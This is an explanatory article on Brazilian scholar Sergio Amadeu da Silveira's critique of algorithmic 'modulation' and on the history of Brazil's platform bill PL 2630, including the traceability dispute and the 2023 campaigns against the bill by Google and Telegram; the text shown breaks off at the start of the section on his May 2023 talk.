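# Sergio Amadeu da Silveira on platform regulation and Brazil's "Fake News" bill (PL 2630)

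## Who Silveira is, and his early criticism of paid reach on Facebook

Sergio Amadeu da Silveira, whom the Brazilian press usually calls Sérgio Amadeu, is a Brazilian political scientist who teaches at the Federal University of ABC (UFABC), a public university in greater São Paulo. He argues that the law must limit the power of digital platforms, meaning the social networks, search engines and messaging apps that carry what people post and often decide who sees it. He took part in the dispute over Bill 2630 of 2020 (PL 2630), a proposed law on platforms that its supporters call the "Fake News bill" and its opponents call the "Censorship bill". He was already criticizing the companies in 2017, when he objected to a change in Brazil's electoral law that let candidates pay Facebook to show their posts to more people.

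He came to the subject through government work as well as research. According to Latinoamérica21's short biography, *Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira*, he coordinated electronic government for the city of São Paulo and created its Telecentros project, a network of public internet centres, in 2001 and 2002. From 2003 to 2005 he was president of the National Institute of Information Technology, a federal body under the president's chief of staff. He also served two terms on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), whose members come from government, business, academia and civil society. The first ran from 2003 to 2005. In the second, from 2017 to 2020, he held a seat for the scientific and technological community.

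Throughout, he campaigned for free software, whose code anyone may read, change and share, and wrote a book about it. This helps explain why the secrecy of Facebook's software bothered him as much as Facebook's size did.

### Article 19 of the Marco Civil

Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, made a platform liable for harm caused by a user's post only if the platform failed to act on a specific court order. The English version in WILMAP, Stanford University's database of laws on the liability of internet companies, gives the article's purpose as "to ensure freedom of expression and to prevent censorship".

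Suppose a post falsely accuses a butcher in Santo André of selling spoiled meat, and he complains to the platform. The platform may delete the post under its own rules or leave it up, and at this stage it isn't liable for leaving it up. The butcher then goes to court, where a judge finds the post defamatory and orders the platform to remove it by a certain date. If the platform obeys, only the post's author is liable for the damage. If the platform is able to remove the post but misses the deadline, it becomes liable too. A complaint alone, however well founded, did not make the platform liable.

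If a complaint were enough to create liability, a cautious company would delete almost anything that anyone complained about, since it loses little by deleting a stranger's post. Internet Society's *Article 19 of the Marco Civil* describes the rule as a guard against censorship and arbitrary removal. Among the exceptions were intimate images posted without consent, for which a notice from the person shown was enough. *A responsabilização dos provedores* (2019), a study of such cases, defended removal on notice for these images but advised against it as a general rule. The Supreme Federal Court (STF) narrowed Article 19 in 2025.

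In *Colonialismo tecnológico ou como podemos resistir ao novo eugenismo digital*, an interview with the sociologists Padilha and Facioli (2020), Silveira called the Marco Civil the best internet law that any country had passed, though one with gaps, such as police access to some subscriber records without a judge's approval. He also said that under the law, content could be removed only by court order. That claim goes further than Article 19, which left platforms free to delete posts on their own initiative. The article also did not cover platforms' power to choose the order in which they show posts, and that power worried him in 2017.

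### The electoral reform of October 2017

In the early hours of Thursday 5 October 2017, members of Congress added a clause to a reform of the electoral law. Congresso em Foco's *Reforma eleitoral cria censura na internet sem ordem judicial* reported that the clause let candidates ask platforms directly, without a judge's approval, to remove hate speech, false information or insults aimed at them or their parties. The associations of broadcasters, magazines and newspapers called this unconstitutional censorship. Aureo Ribeiro, the congressman behind the clause, denied this and said it was only a way to prevent guerrilla warfare by fake accounts.

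The news site Brasil de Fato interviewed Silveira that same week, after President Michel Temer had promised to veto the clause. Silveira thought the clause unnecessary because Brazilian criminal law already covered slander and defamation, and platforms already had to supply the data that identified an author. He said a judge must give reasons, explaining that a specific post on a specific network violated a specific person's honour. The law could therefore already reach anonymous accounts, which is a fair reply to Ribeiro. It is a less complete reply to a candidate falsely accused five days before the vote, because a reasoned judgment may come too late to help, a problem Silveira did not address.

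He was more concerned about a part of the reform that he thought was getting too little attention. Until then the law had banned all paid election advertising on the internet. The reform kept the ban but made an exception for boosting (*impulsionamento*), which means paying a platform to show a post to more people. Silveira called the exception an "aberration". He said it put into Brazilian law a term typical of one private foreign platform, which ran on closed algorithms whose workings nobody outside could know. "It controls what is seen," he said of Facebook. If a candidate paid for reach, neither rivals nor electoral authorities could inspect how the platform provided it.

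Silveira also predicted that Facebook would receive nearly all the money campaigns spent online, and he compared the exception to a law allowing paid television advertising only on Globo, Brazil's largest network. Brasil de Fato adds that he saw a risk of imbalance between candidates.

A year earlier, in a conversation published as *Fortalezas do pensamento não podem ser destruídas por bombas* (Silveira and Tramontano, 2016), Silveira had already argued that the internet lets anyone speak in public but makes it hard to be heard. Blogs had competed for attention on fairly open terms. Facebook ended that openness, he said, because people who want a wide audience there must either be favoured by its algorithms or pay. He argued that this gave wealthy groups back the advantage they had when they could buy space in newspapers and on television.

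Silveira's 2017 prediction about a single company was too strong as a description of the law, since the exception covered boosting in general and Google sold it too. Dumba (2025), in a student thesis on the electoral court's rules, describes how Google stopped selling political boosting after the court issued a new resolution in 2024. That left candidates with fewer sellers, so the concentration Silveira feared became more likely, though for a reason he had not foreseen. "Boosting" is also no longer just one company's term. A 2025 law on children's safety online, in the text published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, defines it as artificially increasing a post's reach, visibility or priority in return for payment.

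The evidence on how much paid reach helps campaigns is mixed. InternetLab's *Relatório Você na Mira 3* (2018), a study of spending in the first general election under the new rule, concluded that paid reach alone did not explain successful digital campaigns, and that committed supporters who shared material without payment also mattered. This weakens the idea that the richest candidate buys the result. It weakens Silveira's wider point less, because Facebook's software also determines how far unpaid posts spread.

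Some critics of the old ban wanted more paid advertising online. *Propaganda eleitoral paga na internet deve ser autorizada*, an opinion article in Congresso em Foco, argued that campaigns with less money needed the cheapest and most efficient medium available, and that banning it violated freedom of expression. The argument has some force for a little-known candidate who could never afford other publicity. It also shows that the comparison with Globo is ambiguous. If the law's fault was that it favoured one seller, Congress could have fixed it either by keeping the full ban or by letting every website sell election advertising. Silveira did not say which he preferred. But his complaint about closed algorithms would apply to any platform that sold reach in the same way, so allowing more sellers would have met only half of his objection.

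Taken together, his two objections suggest that judges should decide whether a particular piece of speech is unlawful, while legislation should deal with the platform's control over how far speech travels. This is an interpretation, as he did not state it as a principle in 2017, but his later statements fit it reasonably well. The magazine IHU On-Line, introducing an issue on fake news, summarised his contribution as a warning against trusting a "ministry of truth". In *Internet, democracia e eleições*, the slides for a talk in November 2018, Silveira (2018) asked how to guarantee freedom of expression in the face of algorithmic power, and how to limit economic power. In April 2020 he told Padilha and Facioli that people who "naively" wanted to fight fake news were attacking basic rights in the Marco Civil, and that destroying those rights would not stop the far right's disinformation.

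The Marco Civil contains a precedent for such a division. Its net neutrality rule forbids telephone and cable companies to favour or slow down traffic according to its content, but it leaves companies that own a feed free to discriminate between messages. Silveira describes the fight for the rule at length in the same interview. He does not draw the parallel himself, but his complaint about Facebook closely resembles the argument for net neutrality.

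### What he means by modulation

Silveira calls the platform's power over reach "modulation", a term he took from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze, who wrote about "societies of control", and Gilbert Simondon, who wrote about technology. His main text on it, *A noção de modulação e os sistemas algorítmicos* (Silveira, 2019), first appeared as a book chapter in 2018. It defines modulation as a process of controlling which content people see, whether words, images or sounds. The platform can do this by finding suitable material among its users' posts and directing it to chosen people, without writing anything itself.

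A platform records what a user clicks, which links she opens, how long she stays on each page and which comments she deletes. It builds a profile of her from these records, perhaps adding databases from elsewhere, and updates the profile as it tracks her from day to day. It then narrows what she sees to a handful of options that will keep her comfortable, active on the site and receptive to advertising. She still chooses, usually among several things, but only from what the platform has selected. Advertisers pay to reach groups of people with similar profiles. Other writers call these groups bubbles, but Silveira prefers "samples" because the platform puts them together for buyers.

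Since the companies keep their software secret, he looked for evidence in their patents. His 2018 slides quote one about search inside a social network. In its example, a user with fewer than five friends on the network searches for "Johnson" at an event where there are two Johnsons, a friend and a stranger. The friend would normally come first, but the network can move the stranger to the top to encourage the user to make more friends. This makes a meeting with the stranger more likely without lying to the user or hiding anything from him. The patent also provides for raising results to suit the search provider's business aims.

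As an example of profiling, Silveira's 2019 article discusses a Samsung patent for a device that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as typing speed, use of the backspace key, the shaking of the phone and the light in the room. In the patent's example, 23 characters a minute, three uses of backspace, ten shakes and a few other readings indicate "fright" with 74% confidence. Silveira counted 5,162 similar patents, but he concedes that companies leave many patents unused and hold them only to block competitors. The patents are therefore evidence of what companies thought worth owning, but they cannot show how Facebook's feed affected Brazilian voters in 2018.

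Older theories of propaganda, as Silveira summarises them, explain influence by the content of a message, such as a speech or a news story. Modulation can leave every message as its author wrote it and influence people only through the selection of what they see. His definition also implies a contrast with censorship, although he does not spell it out in the article. If a candidate for mayor posts a plan to cut bus fares, a censor would take the post down. A platform that modulates would leave it up, where anyone with the link can read it, but show it to three hundred people instead of thirty thousand. The candidate would have no deletion to challenge and might never find out. Article 19 offered no remedy in such a case, since there was no unlawful post for a judge to rule on.

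The concept of modulation fits some services better than others. Silveira told Padilha and Facioli that far-right groups spread distorted information mainly through WhatsApp, which delivered messages without a ranked feed like Facebook's. His 2018 slides list modulation on WhatsApp too, alongside mass-messaging tools and data mining. But campaigns there choose who sees what through their lists of telephone numbers, without the company's ranking software, so a law about ranking would not affect them.

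He was also more careful about platforms' effects than his vocabulary suggests. The 2019 article maintains that platforms shape perception and behaviour on a previously unimaginable scale, but in the 2020 interview he admitted that, because outsiders cannot audit the systems, "we cannot prove" that they favour hate speech or extreme positions. He said that YouTube's algorithm *might* widen the reach of far-right videos, and that the claim that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica won the 2016 American election for Donald Trump still needed proof. He and his colleagues were studying the size of disinformation's effect. His case for regulation therefore rests less on measured harm than on the democratic argument that a society cannot tell whether its political contest is fair while private companies secretly control visibility. One can accept this argument and still doubt that modulation changes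 many votes.

He proposed few remedies at this stage. The 2019 article describes privacy and data protection law as the only thing that could limit the trade in personal data, but expresses doubt that it will do much. Such laws generally depend on consent, and people who need a service can seldom refuse its terms. His 2018 slides end with a call for "regulation of the algorithmised public sphere" but list no rules under it.

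## What the bill said, and how it changed from 2020 to April 2023

PL 2630 started in May 2020 as a bill against disinformation. By April 2023 it had become a general bill on the duties of large platforms, and little remained of the rules that had divided the Senate.

Senator Alessandro Vieira introduced the bill on 13 May 2020. The stated purpose of *PL 2630/2020* (Vieira, 2020) was to discourage harmful abuse or manipulation of social networks and messaging services. The bill exempted services with fewer than two million users. It defined disinformation as content that was unequivocally false or misleading, open to verification and potentially harmful, with an exception for humour and parody. The good practices it listed for platforms included using independent fact-checkers, labelling content the checkers found to be false, limiting its sharing and ending its artificial promotion.

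This first version dealt quite directly with algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that a platform's software gives to some posts, because a platform could have cut a post's reach without deleting it. But somebody first had to rule that the post was false. Angelo Coronel, the senator who redrafted the bill as its rapporteur, removed the definition. Coronel (2020) argued that calling information false is itself the checker's opinion, and that restricting posts on that basis would allow a kind of censorship. His objection resembles Silveira's earlier warning against a "ministry of truth".

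Coronel wanted to make it easier to find the people behind illegal messages. His version provided for identifying users, and it required telephone companies to verify the owners of prepaid numbers and messaging apps to keep records of who forwarded what. It also created an advisory council in Congress. The Senate passed the bill on 30 June 2020 by 44 votes to 32, less than seven weeks after Vieira introduced it. According to Brasil de Fato, the version the Senate passed was the fifth.

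### The traceability rule

Article 10, the rule on forwarding records, caused the longest dispute. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, reproduces it in full. A message counted as mass-forwarded once more than five users had sent it, within 15 days, to groups, broadcast lists or anything similar. The company that owned the app then had to record which users had done this, the date and time, and how many people had received the message, and keep that record for three months. If the total number of recipients stayed under 1,000, the company had to destroy the record. Only a judge could order access, and only to obtain evidence about the mass forwarding of illegal content for a criminal investigation or trial.

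Suppose that on 1 August Ana writes a message falsely accusing a named nurse of injecting patients with water instead of vaccine, and sends it to the 180 other people in her building's group. By 10 August five more people have forwarded it, to groups with 240, 150, 200, 90 and 210 other members. That makes six senders and, if nobody belongs to two of the groups, 1,070 recipients. The company must now keep a record of the six accounts, the time each one sent the message and the total number of recipients. If the nurse goes to the police and a judge approves, investigators will see from these records that Ana sent the message first. If the last group had only 100 other members, the total would be 960 and the company would have to delete the records.

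If Ana instead sends the message privately to her brother, and he posts it in the building's group, he becomes the first sender on record and she does not appear. ITS Rio pointed out this gap. The record would also include a neighbour who forwarded the message only to ask whether it was true.

Timing was a more serious difficulty. On 1 August nobody can know that Ana's message will reach a thousand people. To have the record on 10 August, the company must log her message when she first sends it, along with every other message anyone sends to a group, though almost none of them will spread. ITS Rio therefore concluded that the thresholds limited what companies kept but not what they had to collect.

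Privacy groups made this their main objection. Before the Senate vote, Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations, warned against "gigantic" databases of personal information controlled by private companies, in a statement quoted by Brasil de Fato. After the vote, it argued that the rule violated the presumption of innocence by treating any widely shared message as suspect without a sign of illegality. Data Privacy Brasil (2020), a research association, wrote that the draft then before the Senate turned all citizens into suspects under permanent surveillance. A month later, the association's *Rastreabilidade, metadados e direitos fundamentais* (2020) examined whether the rule was proportionate to its aim.

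Veridiana Alimonti, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, presented the group's objections at a Chamber of Deputies hearing in August 2021. According to the Chamber's *Relatório do Grupo de Trabalho Aperfeiçoamento da Legislação Brasileira*, she said that data about a message, such as who sent it and when, can reveal a good deal about a person, and that Article 10 would tie such data to the message's content.

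Coronel told Congresso em Foco in June 2020 that the rule was a "pillar" of the bill and that he wouldn't give it up. Pablo Ortellado, a professor at the University of São Paulo, defended the rule at the same hearing as Alimonti. He said that people also use messaging apps for mass communication, and that investigators had no technical means of finding where an illegal message started. He argued that the company could store the forwarding record without decrypting anything. Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper who also defended the rule, said it would trace only a tiny share of messages, and that the requirement for a court order protected even those.

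Hartmann was right about which records would survive and who could see them. But he did not answer the objection about timing, because the company would still have to log the messages it later discarded. Critics sometimes overstated their case on encryption. ITS Rio said companies would have to keep copies of all forwarded messages, but the article required only records of sending and protected the content. ITS Rio argued more convincingly that the app would need to compute a code from each message, and that because identical messages would have the same code, anyone who already had the text could find out where it had gone. This would make messages less secret even if nobody could read one they didn't already have.

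### Silveira's testimony and the 2021 rewrite

The bill reached the Chamber in July 2020, went through a series of public debates, and then stalled. Bia Barbosa, a journalist active in the digital rights coalition, wrote in 2021 that it had been frozen for more than six months while the Chamber changed its leadership. In June 2021 the Chamber's president, Arthur Lira, gave it to a working group, with Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil as rapporteur. The group held 15 hearings with more than 150 specialists.

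Silveira spoke at the ninth, on 2 September 2021. This is his only known dated statement on the bill from before May 2023, and only a few lines of paraphrase survive in the group's report, so the wording is not his. According to the report, he repeated his 2016 argument that it had become easier to speak and harder to be heard, and said that disinformation works by turning things into spectacle. He did not think that making disinformation a crime was the solution. He agreed with critics of Article 10, saying that it would make companies store information "in a loop" and lead to excessive surveillance. The phrase "in a loop" may refer to the constant logging that ITS Rio described, but the report does not explain it.

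He also told the deputies to ban the platforms' own tools for sending messages in bulk and to require more transparency about their algorithms. Both proposals shift the burden from users to companies. A company that sells bulk messaging knows who its customers are, so the law can forbid the service without requiring a record of what other people forward. But campaigns could turn to software from other suppliers.

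Silva's working group dropped traceability in December 2021. In its report, the group cited the risk of mass surveillance, which many witnesses had raised. The new text banned the sale of mass-messaging software and required apps to detect and block external tools of this kind. A broadcast list could reach only people who had the sender in their contacts and were in the sender's. The text also barred the use of business messaging accounts for election propaganda. These rules partly met Silveira's proposal, although the report doesn't credit him and the ban did not cover all of the platforms' own bulk-messaging tools.

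In criminal cases, a judge could order an app to preserve a particular user's message and call records for 15 days, renewable up to 60, without linking them to content. In Ana's case, the police would first have to suspect Ana. They could no longer start from the message and work backwards, which Ortellado had wanted to let them do.

The group also removed the rules on identifying users, a change Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2020) had proposed. It extended the bill to search engines and raised the size threshold to ten million registered users. It replaced the Senate's council with CGI.br, on which Silveira had sat until 2020. Jonas Valente, a communications researcher, welcomed the inclusion of search engines and CGI.br's new role.

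One less noticed change would have required platforms to report when they reduced a post's reach under their own rules, as well as when they deleted it, and to tell the user why and offer a review. A candidate would have found out, for example, if a platform had deliberately limited the reach of their post on bus fares. But if the ranking software had placed other posts higher from the start, the platform would have had no decision under its rules to report. Much of what Silveira calls modulation would therefore not have been disclosed.

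The group also let politicians and senior officials go to court to restore accounts that a platform had restricted, and it extended the legal immunity of members of Congress to their social media posts. The bill was meant to reduce the platforms' discretion over public debate, but these changes would have given the most protection to people who already had large audiences.

### The urgency votes

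Supporters then tried to take the bill straight to the floor of the Chamber under an urgency procedure. On 6 April 2022, deputies voted 249 to 207 in favour, but the attempt failed because it needed 257 votes, an absolute majority of the Chamber.

A year later Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was president, and supporters of his predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court on 8 January 2023. In April the government sent Orlando Silva its own proposal for the bill. On 25 April the Chamber approved urgency by 238 votes to 192. Urgency had received more votes in 2022, but this time it needed only a majority of those voting.

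Part of the right had meanwhile changed its view of the technology companies. Sóstenes Cavalcante, a deputy in Bolsonaro's Liberal Party who had been a member of the working group, told Agência Pública that his side used to see them as enemies who favoured the left, and that relations improved after PL 2630. Falavigno and Kuhn (2024) attribute the bill's restrictive changes and its delays to strong lobbying by the companies. Lobbying is a plausible explanation for the delays, but it does not explain the loss of the traceability rule well, because most of the privacy specialists who testified opposed the rule too, not only WhatsApp.

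### Orlando Silva's text of April 2023

Silva (2023) presented his new version on 27 April, two days after the urgency vote. IDP (2023), a law school in Brasília, counted 66 articles in it, against 59 in the government's proposal. The new version covered social networks, search engines and messaging services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil.

The bill's duty to assess systemic risks, which arise from a service's design or operation, came closest to addressing Silveira's complaint about algorithms. A platform would have to examine whether its systems, including those that rank and recommend posts, helped to spread illegal content or endangered elections or fundamental rights. It would then have to reduce the risks it found, for example by changing what it recommended. It would also have to explain the main criteria behind its recommendations and pay for an independent audit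 every year. These duties applied to amplification whether or not it was paid for. An audit might have supplied some of the evidence that Silveira had admitted was missing in 2020, though much would have depended on what auditors could see and publish.

The rule on damages was narrower. Under Article 6, as quoted in a document published by the Câmara dos Deputados, platforms could be jointly liable for harm from users' content that the platforms had distributed through "platform advertising". This included boosting, which Silveira had attacked in 2017. Joint liability means the victim can claim the full sum from the platform instead of pursuing the author.

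Under this clause, a shopkeeper defamed in a video can sue the platform for damages if the video's author paid to boost it, even if no court has ordered its removal. Article 19 of the Marco Civil then generally required such an order before a platform could be held liable. The clause does not cover the same video if the recommendation software shows it to a million people without payment. Courts can easily apply this distinction because payments leave a record. It is harder to defend as a measure of the platform's responsibility, since the platform chose the audience and earned advertising money in both cases.

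Article 6 also made platforms liable for breaching a duty of care, which required them to act diligently against listed kinds of illegal content, including terrorism, racism, crimes against children, violence against women and attacks on the democratic order. The duty applied to a platform's efforts as a whole, so missing a single post would not prove a breach. Platforms could be liable for damages on this ground only during a "security protocol", a period of up to 30 days that the authorities could open when there was an imminent risk or a platform had done too little. In practice the duty would have led mainly to removals, although a platform could also have met part of it by recommending such content less.

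Silva kept a requirement that platforms pay news organisations for the journalism they used. The requirement had already split the bill's supporters in 2021. Renata Mielli of the digital rights coalition asked the working group to remove it, while the broadcasters' association Abratel welcomed it. João Paulo Bachur of IDP warned that platforms might respond by showing less news, which would reduce people's access to it. Fines could reach 10% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, the same ceiling as in the Senate's version.

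The text did not settle who would enforce these rules. The government had proposed an autonomous supervisory body, but Silva left it out after opponents attacked it as an instrument of state censorship. CGI.br kept some tasks, such as drawing up guidelines, but it had no experience of punishing companies, and the question of who could open a security protocol was left to later regulation. The omission mattered most for the risk assessments, because someone has to review a platform's account of its own algorithms and be able to reject it, whereas a business can go to court itself to claim damages.

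The digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede responded to the problem on 28 April, the day after Silva presented his text, with a statement calling for autonomous institutions with public participation. Its *Contribuições para a Consulta do CGI.br sobre Regulação de Plataformas Digitais* (2023) cites that statement. No statement by Silveira on the supervisory body is known from before May 2023, and the notes that CGI.br issued while he was a member are not evidence of his personal view.

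## The campaigns by Google and Telegram, and Silveira's defence of the bill in May 2023

The Chamber planned to vote on Orlando Silva's text on 2 May 2023, five days after he presented it. Google had by then publicly opposed the bill for more than a year, and on the day before the planned vote it used its own search page to campaign against it. The messaging app Telegram sent its Brazilian users a message against the bill a week later. Silveira defended the bill in a talk on 6 May, after Google's search page campaign and before Telegram's message.

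### Google's campaign

Google released its public letter against the bill in March 2022, shortly before the first urgency vote. *O que argumenta Google contra o PL "das Fake News"?* (Paes, 2023) collects seven posts about the bill from Google's Brazilian blog and lists the letter under its title, "O PL 2630 pode impactar a internet que você conhece" ("Bill 2630 may affect the internet you know"). Fabio Coelho, the president of Google in Brazil, was the campaign's main spokesman that spring. He objected mainly to paying for news.

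In April 2023 Marcelo Lacerda, Google's director of government relations in Brazil, published posts asking for the bill to be delayed. Google then paid Meta to show advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that linked to the posts. Fonseca (2023), a reporter for Agência Pública, found in Meta's advertising records that Google had spent more than R$670,000 (about US$135,000) on them since April. It spent more than R$470,000 of that in the week from 30 April to 6 May, when it was the largest political advertiser on the two networks. Its previous campaign there, in November 2022, had cost less than R$100.

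In one 15-second video advertisement, Google warned that the bill could increase confusion about what was true or false in Brazil and asked viewers to contact their representative that same day. It aimed the campaign at judges, lawyers, city councillors, civil servants and business owners, among others. Half of the advertisements in the last week lacked the label that Meta requires on political material, without which the public cannot see an advertisement's cost or reach. Santini, Mattos and colleagues (2024), in *Unfair Play*, counted nine unlabelled advertisements between 20 April and 3 May. After Meta had added the labels, its records showed that Google had paid up to US$148,000 for up to 6.3 million impressions. Fewer people than that saw the advertisements, because each showing counts as an impression.

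On 1 May, a public holiday, Google put a link under the search box on its home page. The link first told users that the bill could make their internet worse. Google later replaced this with the warning about true and false, according to The Brazilian Report's *Telegram moves against Fake News Bill*. Both versions led to Lacerda's argument on the company blog. NetLab UFRJ, a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, put visits to the blog at 1,082,320 that day and 745,153 the next.

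YouTube, which Google owns, showed creators a blue banner on the page they use to manage their channels, warning of a "negative impact" on them. One creator told the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo that it felt like a kind of coercion, since creators depend on the company for their income.

### What the companies and other critics objected to

The companies' best argument was that the bill could lead platforms to delete lawful posts. In the text behind the YouTube banner, Google wrote that fear of liability would push it to remove content "aggressively". For example, if a user posted an angry call to surround Congress and a platform's lawyers could not tell whether he meant a peaceful protest or an attack on the democratic order, the cautious choice would be to delete the post. Article 19 of the Marco Civil guarded against this danger. Silva's text of the bill reduced it by confining this kind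 of liability to the temporary security protocols.

Coelho argued in 2022 that without a precise definition of journalism, Google would have to pay all sorts of sites merely for listing them in its results. Silva told Congresso em Foco that journalism was easy to define by its methods, such as checking sources. That is true of a large newspaper but much less so of a one-person site that calls itself news. Livres (2023), a Brazilian association that promotes liberal policies, also criticized paying any site that claims to produce journalism. In an article for Congresso em Foco, Henrique Matos, who runs Google's news partnerships in Latin America, proposed a private fund instead, modelled on one in Taiwan. The newspaper association ANJ (2022), whose members had their own stake in the matter, had campaigned for the bill, arguing that Google-style agreements with selected outlets were incentive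 programmes that did not pay what the content was worth.

Lacerda also complained that the bill was being rushed. Congresso em Foco reported that he wanted a debate as long as the one that produced the Marco Civil, and that he pointed to the changes the government had just sent to Silva. Three industry associations asked for a special committee in an open letter that Congresso em Foco published. Deputies had only a long weekend to study Silva's new version, so the complaint was fair about the newest articles, but it was weaker about the bill as a whole, which the Chamber had been discussing since 2020.

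YouTube's team made the objection that conflicts most directly with Silveira's views. It said that explaining how the algorithms distribute content would give an instruction manual to people who want to cheat them. This is a good reason not to publish the ranking code, but a poor reason to refuse a confidential audit, which the bill also included.

Several critics who did not run platforms wanted to amend the bill. The first point in ITS Rio's *9 pontos de atenção sobre o PL das Fake News (PL 2630/20)* (2022) was that extending parliamentary immunity to social networks would make it harder to moderate posts by deputies and senators. A research group at IDP proposed changes to Silva's text in April 2023. Two days before the planned vote, Laranja's *NetLab UFRJ recommendations on PL 2630* (2023) introduced NetLab's proposals, which called for better rules on access to data. Deputies who found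 fault with the text could therefore seek amendments instead of passing it as written or siding with Google.

### The NetLab study of search results

NetLab also accused Google of using its search results against the bill, a more serious matter than advertising. Between 23 and 28 April, its researchers searched anonymously through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to imitate a Brazilian user with no search history. Google's blog appeared among the main results on the first page, alongside news reports and the official sites of the Chamber and Senate. Pages from Brasil Paralelo, a right-wing video producer, and Boletim da Liberdade, owned by a former deputy who was campaigning against the bill, also appeared there.

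After people searched for "PL 2630", Google suggested further questions such as "What is the Censorship bill?", although NetLab found that users' most common questions about the bill did not use that name. On 29 April a search for the bill brought up a paid advertisement by Google itself with "Censorship bill" in the title. NetLab concluded that the data "suggest" Google was using search results to turn users against the bill.

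The searches show what a user could see that week, but they are much weaker evidence of why those results appeared. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court copied nine of NetLab's findings into a decision, but none of them compares Google's results with another search engine's or with its own results before the campaign. A company's blog post about "PL 2630" could have reached the first page because many people linked to it or clicked on it, and the campaign itself was sending people there. NetLab was also not a neutral observer, since its study attributed the companies' opposition to the billions they earned from unregulated advertising.

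Google denied the accusation, telling Congresso em Foco that its ranking systems "apply consistently to all pages", including its own. It added that it had used the space under the search box in earlier campaigns and had stated its position openly. Spotify, which does not accept political advertising in Brazil, said it had mistakenly run one of Google's advertisements against the bill.

Analysts who spoke to Congresso em Foco suggested another cause of the opponents' advantage. Platforms keep secret lists of words that count against a post or page, and people who monitor social networks believed "fake news" was on them. If so, the software would have penalized people who wrote "Fake News bill" and spared those who wrote "Censorship bill", probably unintentionally. Neither Google nor Meta had confirmed this when the article appeared. The theory could explain part of the advantage, but not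 the home page link or the banner, which Google chose to display. It would also fit Silveira's general complaint, since a secret rule would have tilted a national debate and nobody outside the companies could check it.

### The orders of 2 May and the postponed vote

A federal prosecutor in São Paulo, Yuri Corrêa da Luz, acted first. In an order of 1 May in the Ministério Público Federal's *Inquérito Civil Público nº 1.34.001.009969/2021-35* (2023), he gave Google and Meta ten days to explain their conduct. He took no position on the bill and accepted that companies may lobby members of Congress and pay for advertising that supports their view. But he thought it might be unlawful for the platforms to make opaque use of means that only they controlled.

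The next day Senacon, the consumer protection secretariat of the Ministry of Justice, ordered Google to label its material against the bill as advertising. It also gave Google two hours from notification to start showing arguments in favour, with a fine of R$1 million for every hour of delay. According to the news site Cleber Toledo, the home page link disappeared soon after the announcement. The justice minister, Flávio Dino, said the aim was to prevent private and "disguised" censorship.

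Labelling was a modest demand, since Google could still speak and readers would know who was speaking. Requiring Google to publish arguments for the bill is harder to defend, because Senacon was part of a government that had sent Silva its own draft of the bill less than a month earlier. A ministry was therefore ordering a private company to publicize the government's side of a dispute in Congress.

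Moraes went further the same afternoon with a decision in Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Inquérito 4.781 Distrito Federal* (2023), an inquiry into false news and threats against the court. He gave Google, Meta, Spotify and Brasil Paralelo one hour to remove all advertisements and texts from Google's blog that attacked the bill, with a fine of R$150,000 per hour for each advertisement. He wrote that pressure groups may lawfully defend their interests, as long as their methods are legal and "morally acceptable". The titles he listed for removal included that of Coelho's letter of March 2022, which concerned an older version of the bill and had been public for over a year. He also gave the companies 48 hours to explain their algorithms and told the police to question their presidents.

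The deputies did not vote on the bill that day. Silva asked for a postponement, saying he had not had time to study other deputies' latest suggestions, according to Congresso em Foco's *PL das Fake News*. According to a later Congresso em Foco article, he asked because he feared defeat. An opponent of the bill said the same on the floor the next day and thanked the people who had demonstrated on 1 May or telephoned their deputies, according to a transcript from the Câmara dos Deputados.

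Santini and colleagues credit the companies' lobbying with interrupting the debate. The lobbying may well have contributed, but the urgency vote a week earlier had already been fairly close, and the evangelical caucus had its own objections to the role of CGI.br. The industry may have contributed to those objections too. *Brazil*, an account by the Dutch research organisation SOMO, reports that an anonymous document circulated among evangelical members with the claim that the bill could lead to a ban on parts of the Bible. It traces the claim to associations that technology companies fund. Nobody has measured how many votes any of this changed, and Santini and colleagues leave open whether the campaign moved public opinion.

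### Telegram's message

On 9 May, Telegram warned its users in Brazil that the country was about to pass a law that would end freedom of expression. Congresso em Foco's *Telegram ataca PL das Fake News em mensagem direta aos usuários* (2023) quotes the short message. In a longer text, Telegram added that companies like it might have to leave the country, that the bill would create permanent surveillance, and that it had gained more than 20 new articles without wide debate. Telegram also told users how to contact their deputies.

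The claim that the bill would give the government censorship powers was wrong. The Brazilian Report found no such powers in it. Telegram was more accurate in saying that platforms would have to decide what was illegal before any court had ruled, although it exaggerated the consequences. Silva told reporters that companies could take part in the debate but not use their structures to distort it.

Moraes responded on 10 May with a second decision in the same inquiry. He gave Telegram one hour to delete the message and send its users a text he had written, which described the original as "flagrant and illicit disinformation" that had fraudulently distorted the debate in order to make users coerce members of Congress. If Telegram refused, the Supremo Tribunal Federal would suspend the app throughout Brazil for 72 hours and fine the company R$500,000 an hour. Anyone who used technical workarounds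 to access the app during a suspension would be fined R$100,000 an hour. Telegram complied that day. Congresso em Foco reported that the company introduced the new message by telling users that a court order obliged it to send the text.

Diogo Coutinho, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, and Beatriz Kira, a researcher at University College London, criticised both Telegram and this order. They called Telegram's message distorted and said it went beyond democratic debate. But they argue in *Nem tanto ao mar, nem tanto à terra* that Moraes had no specific legal basis for suspending the app, and that a suspension would have punished millions of users who had done nothing illegal. They wanted a regulator with settled rules, so that the response would not depend on one judge. Silva's April text did not include such a regulator.

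The Federal Police concluded that Google and Telegram had abused their economic power (Campos da Silva, 2024, *Google and Telegram abused their economic power in campaigns against PL 2630*). But the prosecutor general found no grounds for criminal charges and asked Moraes to close the investigation, which he did.

### Silveira's talk of 6 May

Silveira spoke on a Saturday, four days after the postponement, at a meeting of bloggers and digital activists in São Paulo. The only published record of his remarks is a set of quotations in an article by Rede Brasil Atual (2023), a news outlet that openly favoured the bill. The article says he defended the urgency of a law "along the lines of" PL 2630, which does not necessarily mean he endorsed every clause.

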